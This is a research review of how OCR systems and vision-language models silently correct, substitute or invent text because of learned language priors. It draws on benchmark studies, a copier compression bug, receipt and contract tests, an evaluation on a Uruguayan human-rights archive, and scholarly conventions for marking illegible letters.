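A wider search could account for some of these gains, because greedy decoding sometimes misses the most probable string. Pathirage, Imbert and colleagues (2026), in *DRA-HTR*, separated the two effects. They adapted a reader trained on German manuscripts to the look of English ones, without using any English transcriptions, and compared several decoding methods. Greedy decoding had a CER of 13.5% and beam search alone 13.4%. Adding an n-gram model of five-character sequences lowered it to 10.6%, so nearly all of the improvement came from knowledge of English. A large language model given 20 candidate readings and the neighbouring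 lines reached 9.3%, but took 2.7 seconds per line, compared with 0.25 for the n-gram model. Across all their tests, the gains were mainly in English. Pathirage and colleagues warn that large language models may change the meaning of a line unless the instructions constrain them carefully.

People also rely on context. They identify a briefly flashed letter more accurately inside a word than on its own. If the image has lost a letter, context may be the only evidence left, and a reader that ignored it would make more mistakes. This is a strong argument for using a prior to choose the reading, but it doesn't justify hiding that the reading came from the prior.

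A developer could keep that information by reporting the image score separately from the combined one. The image score may need correction first. Most of PyLaia's confidence scores lay between 0.97 and 0.99, so Tarride and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. The best constant was most often 2. Scaling spread the confidence scores out and strengthened their correlation with accuracy on all 12 datasets. On the Barcelona records, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.71.

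### Expectations learned from training words

A text reader without a dictionary can still learn a prior over letter sequences from its training text. Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018), in *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, trained a CTC reader with LSTM layers on printed sentences from *A Tale of Two Cities* and *Ivanhoe*. They tested it on sentences from *Wuthering Heights* in new fonts, once as written and once with the letters shuffled. The letter shapes were the same in both versions and the letters did not touch, so a reader that used only shapes should have done equally well on both. In Arial Narrow, the character error rate was 0.5% on the normal sentences and 2.9% on the shuffled ones. The difference was smaller in the other two fonts.

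Further tests on short strings suggested that the network used up to five characters of context. In Arial Narrow, it never misread a "j" in familiar four-letter sequences, but it misread 29% of j's in sequences whose letter combinations had not occurred in training. In Times, however, it misread about 72% of e's, many of them as "c", no matter how long the familiar sequence was.

*On Vocabulary Reliance in Scene Text Recognition* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2020) measured this effect in photographs. The researchers retrained four well-known text recognition models on the same images and compared their accuracy on words that had and had not appeared in training. One of the models, CRNN, read 91.1% of the seen words and 68.7% of the unseen ones. The smallest gap for any of the four was 15 percentage points.

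Unseen words may also be harder to read for other reasons, such as unusual lettering. To separate the causes, Wan and colleagues generated new training sets of about 7 million images each. One used a limited vocabulary of real words, one used random strings of characters, and one mixed the two equally. These are the results for an attention decoder and a CTC decoder without additional context layers, on the same collection of test photographs:

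| Decoder | Training text | Words in the vocabulary | Words outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Real words | 93.7% | 61.0% |
| Attention | Random strings | 83.2% | 73.3% |
| Attention | Half of each | 93.0% | 80.1% |
| CTC | Real words | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| CTC | Random strings | 81.8% | 71.5% |
| CTC | Half of each | 86.7% | 74.3% |

A model trained on random strings learns no vocabulary, so its remaining gap of about 10 points reflects the difficulty of the photographs. When the attention decoder was trained on real words, its gap grew to 33 points, and it scored 12 points lower on words outside the vocabulary than the same decoder trained on random strings. Training on a mixture of the two kept nearly all of the benefit on familiar words and gave the best result on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the choice of training text.

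Later systems are more accurate, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar words has persisted. Garcia-Bordils, Mafla and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Vocabulary Challenge Report*, describe a competition with 313,751 word images, of which 42,087 showed strings absent from both the training data and a 90,000-word dictionary. The winner read 81.0% of the familiar words and 59.6% of the unfamiliar ones. Telephone numbers were an exception, with similar accuracy whether or not the number had appeared in training. The organisers suggest this is because digits follow no fixed pattern that a system could learn. The gap was large in most categories that mix letters and digits. *TiCLS* (2026) describes adding a language model to a system that reads text in photographs. The language model helped with both kinds of words, but accuracy was still 93.8% on seen words and 68.7% on unseen ones.

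The rarity of a word's letter sequences matters as well as the rarity of the word itself. Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, sorted the images from six standard tests by how rare the word was and how rare its rarest three-letter sequence was. Nine English recognition models were 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate on images in the rarest fifth on both measures than on those in the middle. For PARSeq, a strong model that writes one character at a time, an unusual letter sequence barely lowered accuracy on common words but lowered it by 7.6 points on rare ones. Its errors included reading the misspelled sign "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES". A much larger image encoder did not help. A model with 1 billion parameters read 86.5% of the rare group correctly, compared with 86.9% for a version with 158 million.

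PARSeq's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.93 in the rare group and 0.89 in the middle group. A confidence threshold would therefore catch a smaller share of errors in the rare group, where errors are most common. The comparison rests on few middle-group errors, because PARSeq got 99.1% of that group right. Zhang attributes the problem to decoders that write one character at a time, and a recent CTC reader did beat PARSeq on the rare group by 2.5 points. But CTC alone doesn't prevent the problem, since the original CRNN also uses it and had the largest drop of all nine.

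The surname problem from the "dog" example also occurs on real forms. Meyer, Guichard and colleagues (2026), in *N-gram Injection into Transformers for Dynamic Language Model Adaptation*, trained four readers on handwritten first names from complaint forms and tested them on surnames from the same kind of form. The handwriting was similar, but the CER was 2.1% to 4.0% on first names and 5.3% to 13.4% on surnames.

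The highest figure in each range belongs to a licence plate reader whose design prevents it from learning which characters tend to follow one another. It did worse than the others even on surnames, so removing the prior did not solve the problem for handwriting. Meyer and colleagues instead built a reader that takes an n-gram model as an input, so users can swap the model without retraining the network. On English words chosen to differ from the training words in their letter pairs, this cut the CER from 18.0% to 10.1%. On surnames, the CER fell only from 5.0% to 4.5%, perhaps because the census list used for the n-gram model contained entries that were not surnames, including numbers.

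### Wrong digits from a copier

A machine can also replace one character with another without a language prior, or even OCR. In July 2013, a company scanned a construction plan on a Xerox copier. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as only 14. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes this case and a table of costs in which a 65 became an 85. OCR was switched off, and the wrong digits were sharp. Someone noticed the 85 only because the costs should have been in ascending order.

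The cause was image compression. To save space, the copier cut the page into small pieces, grouped the pieces that looked alike, stored one from each group and reused it for the rest. If a 6 ended up in a group of 8s, the scan showed a sharp 8. The file format, JBIG2, lets software store the differences between each original piece and its replacement, which would have preserved the 6. Kriesel concludes that Xerox left this step out.

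The copier did not predict what the numbers should be, but its substitution destroyed the visual evidence, whereas a language model leaves the image intact for a person to check. An OCR program processing the copy would be correct to read the digit as an 8, and a well-calibrated one could give that reading a high score.

The copier's administration panel and its 300-page manual warned that characters might change at the "normal" compression setting. Kriesel reports in *Conference call with Xerox* that the company's support staff did not know this. He proposed that Xerox either remove this kind of compression or show a notice with every such scan and watermark the file. The watermark would have worked like a tagged guess for the whole document, since later readers would have seen it too.

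On 13 August, Xerox (2013) said substitution was unlikely for normal documents at the default settings and promised a software patch. By then, Kriesel had reproduced the fault at the default compression level and a higher-than-default resolution. According to Kriesel, Xerox had also confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could affect every compression level on hundreds of thousands of machines. The first patches came out on 22 August. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

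### Errors that pass a spelling check

Dictionaries catch misreadings that are not words, but they miss those that are other real words. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) shows that an attacker can cause such errors deliberately. Small changes to an image of printed text made the OCR program Tesseract replace chosen words with their opposites, although the meaning stayed the same for a human reader. A language model may also miss these errors, because opposites often fit the same sentence.

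The errors carried over to programs that used the OCR text. One that analysed the meaning of texts gave confident wrong answers, and one that sorted documents by subject put them in categories the attacker chose. The attack was much harder to carry out on printed pages. Changes large enough to survive printing and scanning generally made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy, although one altered word got through.

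Later results show that similar errors occur without an attacker. In Zhang's tests, PARSeq read "Reking" as "Relishing" and "Boerien" as "Experience". An English spelling check would accept both outputs and flag the correct readings.

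## Vision-language models that correct the text they were asked to copy

PARSeq, which turned "VEICHLES" into "VEHICLES", is a small network that learned spelling from pictures of words. In a VLM, a large language model writes the transcription, and it has usually learned from an enormous amount of text before it receives any images. VLMs copy clean pages very well, but several experiments show that they also correct clearly printed mistakes without marking the corrections.

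### From patches to words

A VLM's image encoder divides the picture into small squares called patches, and the connector passes them to the language model as visual tokens. In *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) tested VLMs on blurred and distant text. They capped each image at about a million pixels, which gave roughly 1,000 visual tokens in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba.

Shu, Lin and colleagues, in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, a study from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, express the choice of each output token as a probability:

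    p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

V stands for the visual tokens, T for the instruction, and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ for the tokens the model has written so far. The program picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker.

The slice probabilities in a CRNN do not depend on earlier output, and attention decoders usually use only the earlier letters of the same word. A VLM uses all the earlier text on the page. In Tang and Shin's example, this makes "Calories" already a likely word after "Nutrition Facts".

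Tokenisation also favours correct spelling. A common word such as "problem" is typically a single token, while the model has to assemble the typo "prbolem" from fragments such as "pr", "bol" and "em". If the model picks the whole-word token at the first step, it corrects the typo. That token has a single probability for all seven letters, which can't be used to identify the two that were in the wrong order.

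No rule ties an output token to a place on the page. The closest link is attention, the weights that determine how much each visual token contributes to the next word. Tang and Shin took words that a separate OCR program had also located, and checked whether the most heavily weighted patch lay on the word the model was writing. It did in 33% to 41% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance, after they excluded two or three empty patches per image that received about a third of the attention or more. The transcription clearly depends on the right part of the image, but the weights are too imprecise to locate each word for checking. The length of the output is not tied to the image either. On small text, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell into a repetition loop on 14.3% of video frames.

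Vision-language models seem to transcribe text from images using some of the same components they use to copy text. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) traces transcription in two generations of Qwen models to a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. These heads overlap with those that retrieve and copy passages of text, and OCR training mostly changes their relative strength. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *PAR* that models rely less on the image as the transcription gets longer.

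### Altered words on clean pages

Lee and colleagues, the Amazon researchers behind the "prbolem" example, built a test of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They took ordinary web text, changed about 5% of the characters and printed the result sharply. In English, they altered words in three ways:

- scrambling the inner letters ("standard" becomes "sdanartd")
- swapping letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord")
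- replacing every letter at random ("xkpmewqi")

They told general-purpose VLMs to extract all the text and did not mention errors. The altered text was the correct answer.

On English pages, the alterations raised the WER of two traditional OCR programs by at most 0.7 percentage points. Five VLMs specialised for documents lost between 0.1 and 3.4 points, and the general-purpose VLMs lost up to 6.9. The exception was Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which lost no more than 0.23. These are results for six of the 15 systems on pages with scrambled words:

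| System | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Other words wrong on the same pages | Words wrong on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.40% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0.41% | 0.35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24% | 2.45% | 0.73% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27% | 2.18% | 0.35% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialised) | 4.81% | 59% | 3.76% | 0.42% |
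| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46% | 7.89% | 1.34% |

Lee and colleagues' breakdown covers only the words that a system got wrong, although they sometimes describe the restored words as a share of all altered words. Multiplying the two columns gives the rate of silent correction, which is about 4.8% of the scrambled words for InternVL, 2.8% for olmOCR and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. All three systems copied most of the scrambled words correctly.

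Most of the extra errors were in unaltered words. An average English page had about 600 words, of which about 44 were scrambled. By the rates in the table, olmOCR got about 2 of the scrambled words and 21 of the others wrong, compared with 2 or 3 errors on a whole clean page. Lee and colleagues suspect that the restorations and the other errors have a common cause, because models that restored more words also tended to make more errors elsewhere. But the error count includes omitted words, so a skipped line would also raise it. Accuracy on clean text did not predict these problems, since Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B had the same error rate there.

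An earlier version of the study used 1,706 scientific and software documents. When Lee and colleagues swapped in similar-looking letters on the scientific pages, a small Qwen3-VL model restored the original word in 64% of its errors. A version with 235 billion parameters did so in 80% of its errors. The larger model lost slightly less accuracy, but its errors were harder to spot. Tesseract also restored the original in 15% of its errors, so some of these restorations are probably ordinary confusion between similar letters.

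Strengthening the language prior produces the same kind of error. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a training method that restores language skills a small VLM had lost while learning to use images. The retrained model failed on 11 of 50 meaningless strings, compared with 4 before, and turned "PEAEC" into "peace". In a more extreme case, *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses pages into few visual tokens, fell to about 20% on fully random text.

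Karamolegkou and colleagues altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text, and all five VLMs lost more accuracy than either traditional system. In Greek, the heaviest alterations raised the VLMs' median CER by 13 to 42 points and the traditional systems' by 3 to 6. These higher error rates don't prove that the VLMs replaced the altered text with something more plausible, because, as the researchers note, VLMs may simply be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters. On real Greek scans, the researchers also measured how much the image raised the probability of each token. The image contributed less to olmOCR's word substitutions than to its ordinary letter confusions. It contributed more to the word substitutions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, so a wrong but real word can still come from the image.

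### Altered signs and the search for a cause

Shu and colleagues edited a photographed sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and another from "PULL" to "PULLa". VLMs still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". The researchers also assembled 1,740 test items from photographs of text, emphasizing isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 45.3, and the best open model tested, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, scored 48.3. Many of the photographs also had covered, faint or oddly shaped letters, so the low scores do not measure the language prior alone.

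To find where the errors arose, the researchers looked at the layers of the language model. Each layer revises the numbers it receives from the one before, and one can convert the numbers at any layer into a provisional prediction. For the first wrong token in an answer, Shu and colleagues calculated a score at every layer:

score = P(wrong token) ÷ (P(wrong token) + P(right token))

Some intermediate layers favoured the right token, but the final layers sometimes overrode it and produced a wrong answer. Layers that attended more to the text in the image tended to have lower scores.

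Their remedy needs no further training. It first estimates where the text is, by taking the 128 visual tokens most relevant to the question and dropping those whose attention hardly changes between the first and last layers. It then finds the layer that attends most to the remaining ones and mixes a little of it into the final layer:

corrected numbers = 0.9 × final layer + 0.1 × selected layer

This raised Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8 and another model from 46.5 to 50.6, but a third gained only 0.6 points. Replacing the entire final layer worked poorly. The gains support the proposed explanation, although the best result is still 43 points below human performance.

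Lee and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this account. They highlighted one word on each English page in yellow and asked the small Qwen3-VL model to read it. Scrambled words received up to twice as much attention as the originals. The researchers conclude that the model detects the change but fails to act on it.

Their more detailed results, however, show a different pattern for the words that the model corrected. The model restored 20 of 409 scrambled words, and 19 of those were in the quarter of the sample where scrambling had changed the final layer's numbers least. That quarter also received the least attention. None of the restored words had more than seven letters. Scrambled words in general received extra attention, but scrambling barely changed the model's internal numbers for the words it corrected. This is compatible with the finding of Shu and colleagues that weak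 attention to the text goes with plausible errors. A developer who wanted to use these numbers as a warning would find the weakest signal for the corrected words, where a warning matters most.

### Numbers and names

A language prior can restore the word "problem" but helps little with an identification number. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) had GPT-4o and ARIA, an open model, extract information from 3,000 images of Swedish receipts, most of them wrinkled. They compared five fields on each receipt, including the merchant's name and organisation number, which identifies a Swedish company.

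GPT-4o made 351 errors in organisation numbers and 87 in merchant names. Of the wrong numbers, 233 were near misses, such as a 3 for an 8. The researchers classified another 94 as values from the training data with no basis in the image, compared with only 2 of the names. The scoring explains part of the gap between names and numbers, because a name can have several acceptable forms. The researchers also inferred the training-data origin of the supposedly invented values. Most of these closely resembled the correct ones, so some may have been misreadings with several wrong digits.

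Both models had instructions to leave the organisation number empty if they could not find it. GPT-4o did so in 17 of its errors and ARIA in 1,845. ARIA often left the field blank when the number was plainly visible, so neither a blank from ARIA nor an answer from GPT-4o reliably shows whether the number was legible. ARIA also invented 129 values, 110 of which were dates.

*Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, a later paper that compares 2,671 documents with damaged versions of them, supports the difference between numbers and words. Every model tested invented content, and did so more often for numbers than for text. The paper links these errors mainly to the image encoder, with the language model amplifying them, so a strong language prior is not the only cause.

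*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that, among more recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro copied clean page images almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got 99.4% of the words right on one test but only 92.7% of the words that mattered for the task. In an airline record, it copied a 5 as an S.

Lee and colleagues also tested the extraction of ten-character product codes from 150 real documents. Small VLMs that worked directly from the page had a median score of 69%, compared with 94% for systems that ran OCR first and passed the text to a language model. The OCR systems had an advantage, however, because their language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was much larger than the VLMs.

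### A misreading in the transcript

Some businesses run OCR first and then give a VLM both the page image and the transcript. In principle, the model could use the image to catch transcription errors. In *The Legal OCR Trust Gap*, Mahfouz tested this arrangement with two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, on 217 questions about commercial contracts.

A correct transcript helped both models. With Qwen, 34 answers changed from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong, a net gain of 10.6 percentage points. InternVL gained 30.4 points. Mahfouz then changed three characters in transcript clauses containing numbers, and the gains were almost identical, at 10.1 and 29.5 points. The models evidently gave the altered transcripts as much weight as the correct ones, even though the correct figures were in the image.

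Suppose the OCR program reads a 60-day notice period as 80 days. The VLM may repeat the 80 in a fluent summary of the contract, and a lawyer might reasonably assume that a model with access to the page had checked the figure. The gains are averaged over all questions, so they do not show how often an altered figure reaches an answer.

On scanned forms, the models ignored obviously scrambled transcripts, while correct ones lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. Plausible errors are thus more dangerous here too. In Qwen, Mahfouz traced the transcript's influence to four attention heads. Switching them off reversed a side effect in which Korean transcripts led the model to answer in English, but the same change did not work in InternVL.

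### Asking for a literal copy

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to copy everything exactly and correct nothing. Lee and colleagues did this, and also warned that the page might contain typos or random characters. The extra WER caused by scrambled words fell from 2.04 points to 1.07 for the small Qwen3-VL model, and from 1.48 to 1.04 for Qwen3.5-4B. On clean pages, however, the WER of Qwen3-VL rose from 0.29% to 0.66%, so the instruction could cause more errors than it prevents in a collection with few typos. Turning on the models' reasoning mode as well made little difference, and neither model wrote any reasoning.

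Other methods change how the model chooses each token. Yao and colleagues' method disturbs the model's information about word positions and shifts attention back to the image when a prediction seems to come from learned language patterns alone. It reduced the CER by 12% and helped most with long outputs. Contrastive methods compare the model's normal predictions with those it makes when the image is missing or distorted, then favour tokens that depend on the image.

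Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two contrastive methods, M3ID and VCD, on two Qwen models. M3ID lowered the CER by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but raised it by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic. VCD had no significant effect in Greek and lowered the CER by 3.0 and 0.5 points in Arabic. A developer would have to test such a method on the intended script and model before using it.

### When correction is useful

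Many users would rather have a model correct a misspelling such as "prbolem" than copy it. Someone who searches an archive for a word wants to find every page that contains it, including pages where it is misspelled, and someone who dictates a shopping list from a photograph doesn't care how the writer spelled "broccoli". *State-Conditioned Visual Evidence Retrieval for Fine-Grained Perception in Document Vision-Language Models* (2026), which presents a module for closer reading, calls it an open question whether a model should correct spelling or reproduce it. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, defines OCR as faithful transcription and recommends better checks of the output against the image.

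Language models can also correct the errors of an OCR program. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the CER by 45% on average in a test on old newspapers. A smaller model, Qwen3 32B, added text of its own and raised the CER of one OCR program's output from 3.7% to 4.8%. This is a different kind of correction, because the goal was to recover what the newspaper had printed, including any typos.

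Correction is harder to justify when the reader isn't told about it. A program can always correct a faithful copy later, but a reader who has only the corrected copy can't recover the original spelling. The corrections are also inconsistent. Gardella and colleagues found that a model corrected one Spanish misspelling and left another, so its output was neither a faithful copy nor a clean text. In a court exhibit or a historical edition, inconsistent correction may be worse than consistent correction, because the remaining typos make the copy look literal.

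### From altered text to illegible text

The altered words in the Amazon tests and the edited signs were legible, so errors on them do not show how a model behaves when the letters are illegible. With less evidence in the image, the model might rely more on its prior, or it might detect the lack of evidence and refuse to transcribe the text.

Tang and Shin tested something closer to this case. Volunteers filmed household objects while walking backwards, so the sharp first frame supplied the correct text for the blurred ones that followed. Tang and Shin instructed each model to output nothing if no text was legible. On frames where the letters were at most 20 pixels high, GPT-5 returned nothing 14.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the newer GPT-6 Astra and 6.5% for the open model Kimi K2.6.

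These models can therefore refuse, but the percentages do not show whether they refused on the right frames. Many frames still contained some readable words, and there was no approved response for a model that could read the brand name on a bottle but not the ingredients. A lower refusal rate could mean that a model read the text more accurately or that it guessed more often.

Tang and Shin also trained their own reader, Hawkeye, on these videos. The training target for every frame was the transcript from the sharp view, even when some words were no longer visible. They acknowledge that this could reward guessing. Hawkeye read more words correctly than the Qwen models it was built from and fell into fewer repetition loops. With the loops excluded, the share of its words that were absent from the true text was no lower than for the Qwen models.

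## An archive test in which models invented text for unreadable regions

The Berrutti Archive holds over 3 million microfilmed pages, most of them typewritten reports by government agencies from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The films sat in boxes for decades until the defence minister, Azucena Berrutti, discovered them in 2006. Historians and human rights investigators use the pages to reconstruct state violence and identify its victims. If an OCR system misses a name, a family searching for a relative may never find the file, and an added name can falsely link someone to events.

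Belzarena, Mowlavi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy*, introduced a public set of 175 pages and rated 46 as low quality, 55 as medium and 74 as high. Typical flaws are stamps, dirt, and too much or too little ink. The scans are pure black and white, so there are no shades of grey to help distinguish a faint stroke from a speck.

### Good typical pages and very bad ones

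In July 2026, Gardella and colleagues reported how well 17 OCR systems read these pages. They used only open systems that could run locally, because the archive's privacy rules restrict sending pages to outside companies, so the results don't cover the leading commercial models. Four were traditional OCR systems, ten were VLMs specialised for documents and three were general-purpose VLMs. They ran one of the general-purpose models, Qwen 3.6, with and without its reasoning mode.

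The researchers compared each output with a human transcription, ignoring formatting marks but counting capitals, accents and punctuation. These are some of the results:

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Qwen 3.6 without reasoning | General VLM | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialised VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
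| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Specialised VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

Qwen with reasoning had a median CER (the score of its middle page) less than a third of that of DocTR, the best of the traditional readers, but its mean CER was higher. Qwen's 88 best pages had a CER of at most 1.72%, so the other 87 must have averaged at least 20.7% to bring the overall mean to 11.17%. By the same calculation, DocTR's 87 worst pages averaged between 14.8% and 20.5%. Qwen was therefore much better on a typical page but worse when it failed, although the two systems may have failed on different pages.

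A handful of pages can account for much of this difference. CER can exceed 100%, because every character a model adds counts as an insertion, and a single page with a CER of 500% would raise the mean by almost 3 points. In a follow-up on the same pages, *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026) point out that tables and lists can also raise the CER, even when the words are recognisable, because the system puts them in a different order.

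The reference text has its own errors. *Improving OCR using internal document redundancy* says that human experts produced it by correcting Tesseract's output, and *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025) cautions that human transcriptions rarely reach a CER of zero. When the median is as low as 1.72%, some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the reference.

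### Four kinds of failure

Gardella and colleagues read the transcriptions and found four recurring problems. The most visible was missing text, where models left out the beginning, middle or end of a page, or stopped transcribing and repeated the same tokens over and over, often after a long row of dots. These failures raise the CER sharply, and an archivist could catch many of them by checking the length of the output.

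The second was the inconsistent spelling correction mentioned earlier. Surya did less of this than the other VLMs, but it often read ambiguous letters on Spanish pages as English words. DocTR did not appear to correct spelling, though it sometimes misread the misspelled words.

The third was added text that matched nothing on the page. Some models added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. The fourth was substitution, in which a model replaced one person's name with another's or one country with another. The sentence was still fluent, and the CER hardly changed. In most of the researchers' examples of substitution, the print was legible, so a model that reliably marked illegible text would still have made these errors.

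Mariño and colleagues later annotated 5,209 mentions of people, dates, places, organisations and identifiers, and checked which ones appeared exactly in each transcription. Qwen reproduced 84.9% of the personal names without reasoning, but only 59.1% with reasoning, the setting with the best median CER. DocTR reproduced 53.0%, and no other system reached 60%. Lists may explain part of the drop, since one page has 375 annotated items and a model that skips such a page misses all of them.

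DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth when the researchers allowed two wrong characters per item, because many of its mistakes were missing accents or an "n" for an "ñ". An archive search that tolerates small differences would still find "Munoz" for "Muñoz", but it would not find a person whose name a model had replaced with a different one. The measure also counts only items that were on the page, so invented names don't lower a system's score.

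### Plausible words where nothing could be read

The prompt for the Uruguayan pages told the models, "Do not invent missing text. Use [ilegible] only for unreadable text." Gardella and colleagues examined a badly degraded region in which no text was recoverable. Most of the VLMs they compared wrote plausible words there instead of marking it unreadable, and different models wrote different words.

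The error analysis is qualitative and based on examples, so it establishes that several models invent text but not how often each one does. It also can't show which model invents text least, or whether a model that invented words in one place used the mark correctly in another.

The instruction may also have been too weak. The word "only" discourages overuse of the mark, and a model that could make out half a word was given no way to flag a guess. Systems with a fixed prompt never received the instruction, so if they invented text, that is not evidence that they ignored the option to use the mark. A fairer test would give every model the same options and vary the wording of the instruction.

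The scoring also would not have rewarded a model for declining to guess. If the reference text leaves out the unreadable region, the ten-character mark "[ilegible]" counts as ten insertions, the same as an invented ten-letter word, while an invented "de" counts as only two.

### What disagreement between models reveals

Gardella and colleagues take the differing words as evidence that the models were relying on their language priors. Models reading a clear line depend on the same ink, so they should return nearly the same text. Without legible ink, each model has to rely on what it learned in training, which differs between models.

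This is a reasonable inference, but the models may also disagree because they have different image encoders, and one may process a speck as an "l" while another processes it as a "t". To separate the two explanations, a researcher could replace the damaged region with a different smudge or a blank patch and run the models again. A word that stays the same probably came from the prior. Karamolegkou and colleagues made a similar comparison to measure how much the image raised the probability of each token.

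Whatever the cause, if three models return three different names for the same spot, at least two are wrong, and someone should look at the page. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of disagreement as an automatic filter. Several VLMs read the same image, and a program measures how similar their outputs are. If they agree closely enough, the system accepts the result. Otherwise it sends the image to a stronger VLM. That makes sense for difficult handwriting, but where no text survives, a stronger model may only produce a better-sounding guess. It would be safer to send the image to a person or mark the text as illegible.

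Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose a stain hides the last word of "República Oriental del Uruguay", the country's official name. Every model would probably supply "Uruguay" and be right without having read it. If the hidden word were a common surname, they could all be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. In one set of questions, two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so an archive that compared only the best VLMs might miss some of their mistakes.

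A traditional OCR system could be a better check because it tends to make different errors. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining systems for this reason but have not tested the idea. The second system would add little computing time, since Mariño and colleagues timed DocTR at 0.57 seconds per page and Qwen at 53.9. But DocTR got about a quarter of the words wrong on the median page, so a program that flagged every difference would give staff too many to review. It would have to ignore missing accents and focus on names, dates and numbers. Gardella and colleagues also propose checking whether a VLM's token probabilities are lower when it invents text, which would make a second system unnecessary.

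### How editors mark doubtful and lost letters

The TEI and EpiDoc tags for doubtful and illegible text have older counterparts in print, the Leiden Conventions, which scholars of inscriptions and papyri agreed on at a meeting in the Dutch city in 1931. The main signs and tags correspond as follows:

| State of the letters | Leiden sign | Digital tag |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that are ambiguous without the context | a dot under each letter | unclear |
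| Traces that nobody can identify | one dot per letter | gap, with the reason "illegible" |
| Lost letters that the editor restores | [abc] | supplied, with the reason "lost" |
| Lost letters that the editor does not restore | [...] | gap |

EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters (Leiden underdotted)* (2025) gives the example "Ṭ[rai]ani", from the Latin name Traianus. Only traces of the T survive, the editor has supplied "rai", and "ani" is clear. Editors must put a dot under any letter that would be ambiguous out of context, even if the surrounding text makes them certain of the word. This separates what is visible from what the editor expects, whereas a VLM's plain transcription merges the two.

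*Illegible Characters, Quantity Known* (Vanderbilt and Tupman, 2026) tells editors to record the number of letters in a gap tag when the traces are unrecognisable but the number is known. The count helps later researchers because, for example, a nine-letter surname cannot fit a four-letter gap. A transcription guide from Queen Mary University of London (2017) uses the same tag for a word that is illegible because a scribe scraped it away.

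Editors may guess at unclear text as long as they mark the guess. Under the manual of the BDMP, a project on Samuel Beckett's manuscripts, transcribers put an educated guess inside an unclear tag. UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions* gives the example of a signature that the editors read as "J. Henderson". They give the reading low certainty, note that the handwriting is hard to read, and keep the tag permanently. The Uruguayan prompt had a rough equivalent of the gap tag but no equivalent of the unclear tag, so a model with a good guess had to either present it as certain or discard it.

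Such marks also work on a large scale. The Text Creation Partnership, which produces searchable texts of early printed books, has its typists enter a dollar sign for each missing or illegible letter, and reviewers convert the signs into gap tags. But according to FromThePage's *Unclear Text*, documentation for a transcription website, a TEI export keeps the unclear tag while a plain-text export removes it, so a name that a volunteer marked as a guess then looks like any other name.

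### Other tests on historical documents

Several other evaluations have found that systems with lower error rates can make errors that are harder to notice. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) trained two systems on lines of eighteenth-century print. Qwen2.5-VL had a CER of 0.60%, compared with 1.05% for TrOCR, a smaller model built for OCR. Qwen handled poor scans better but sometimes silently regularised old spellings. TrOCR preserved them more consistently, but its mistakes were more likely to cause others later in the line.

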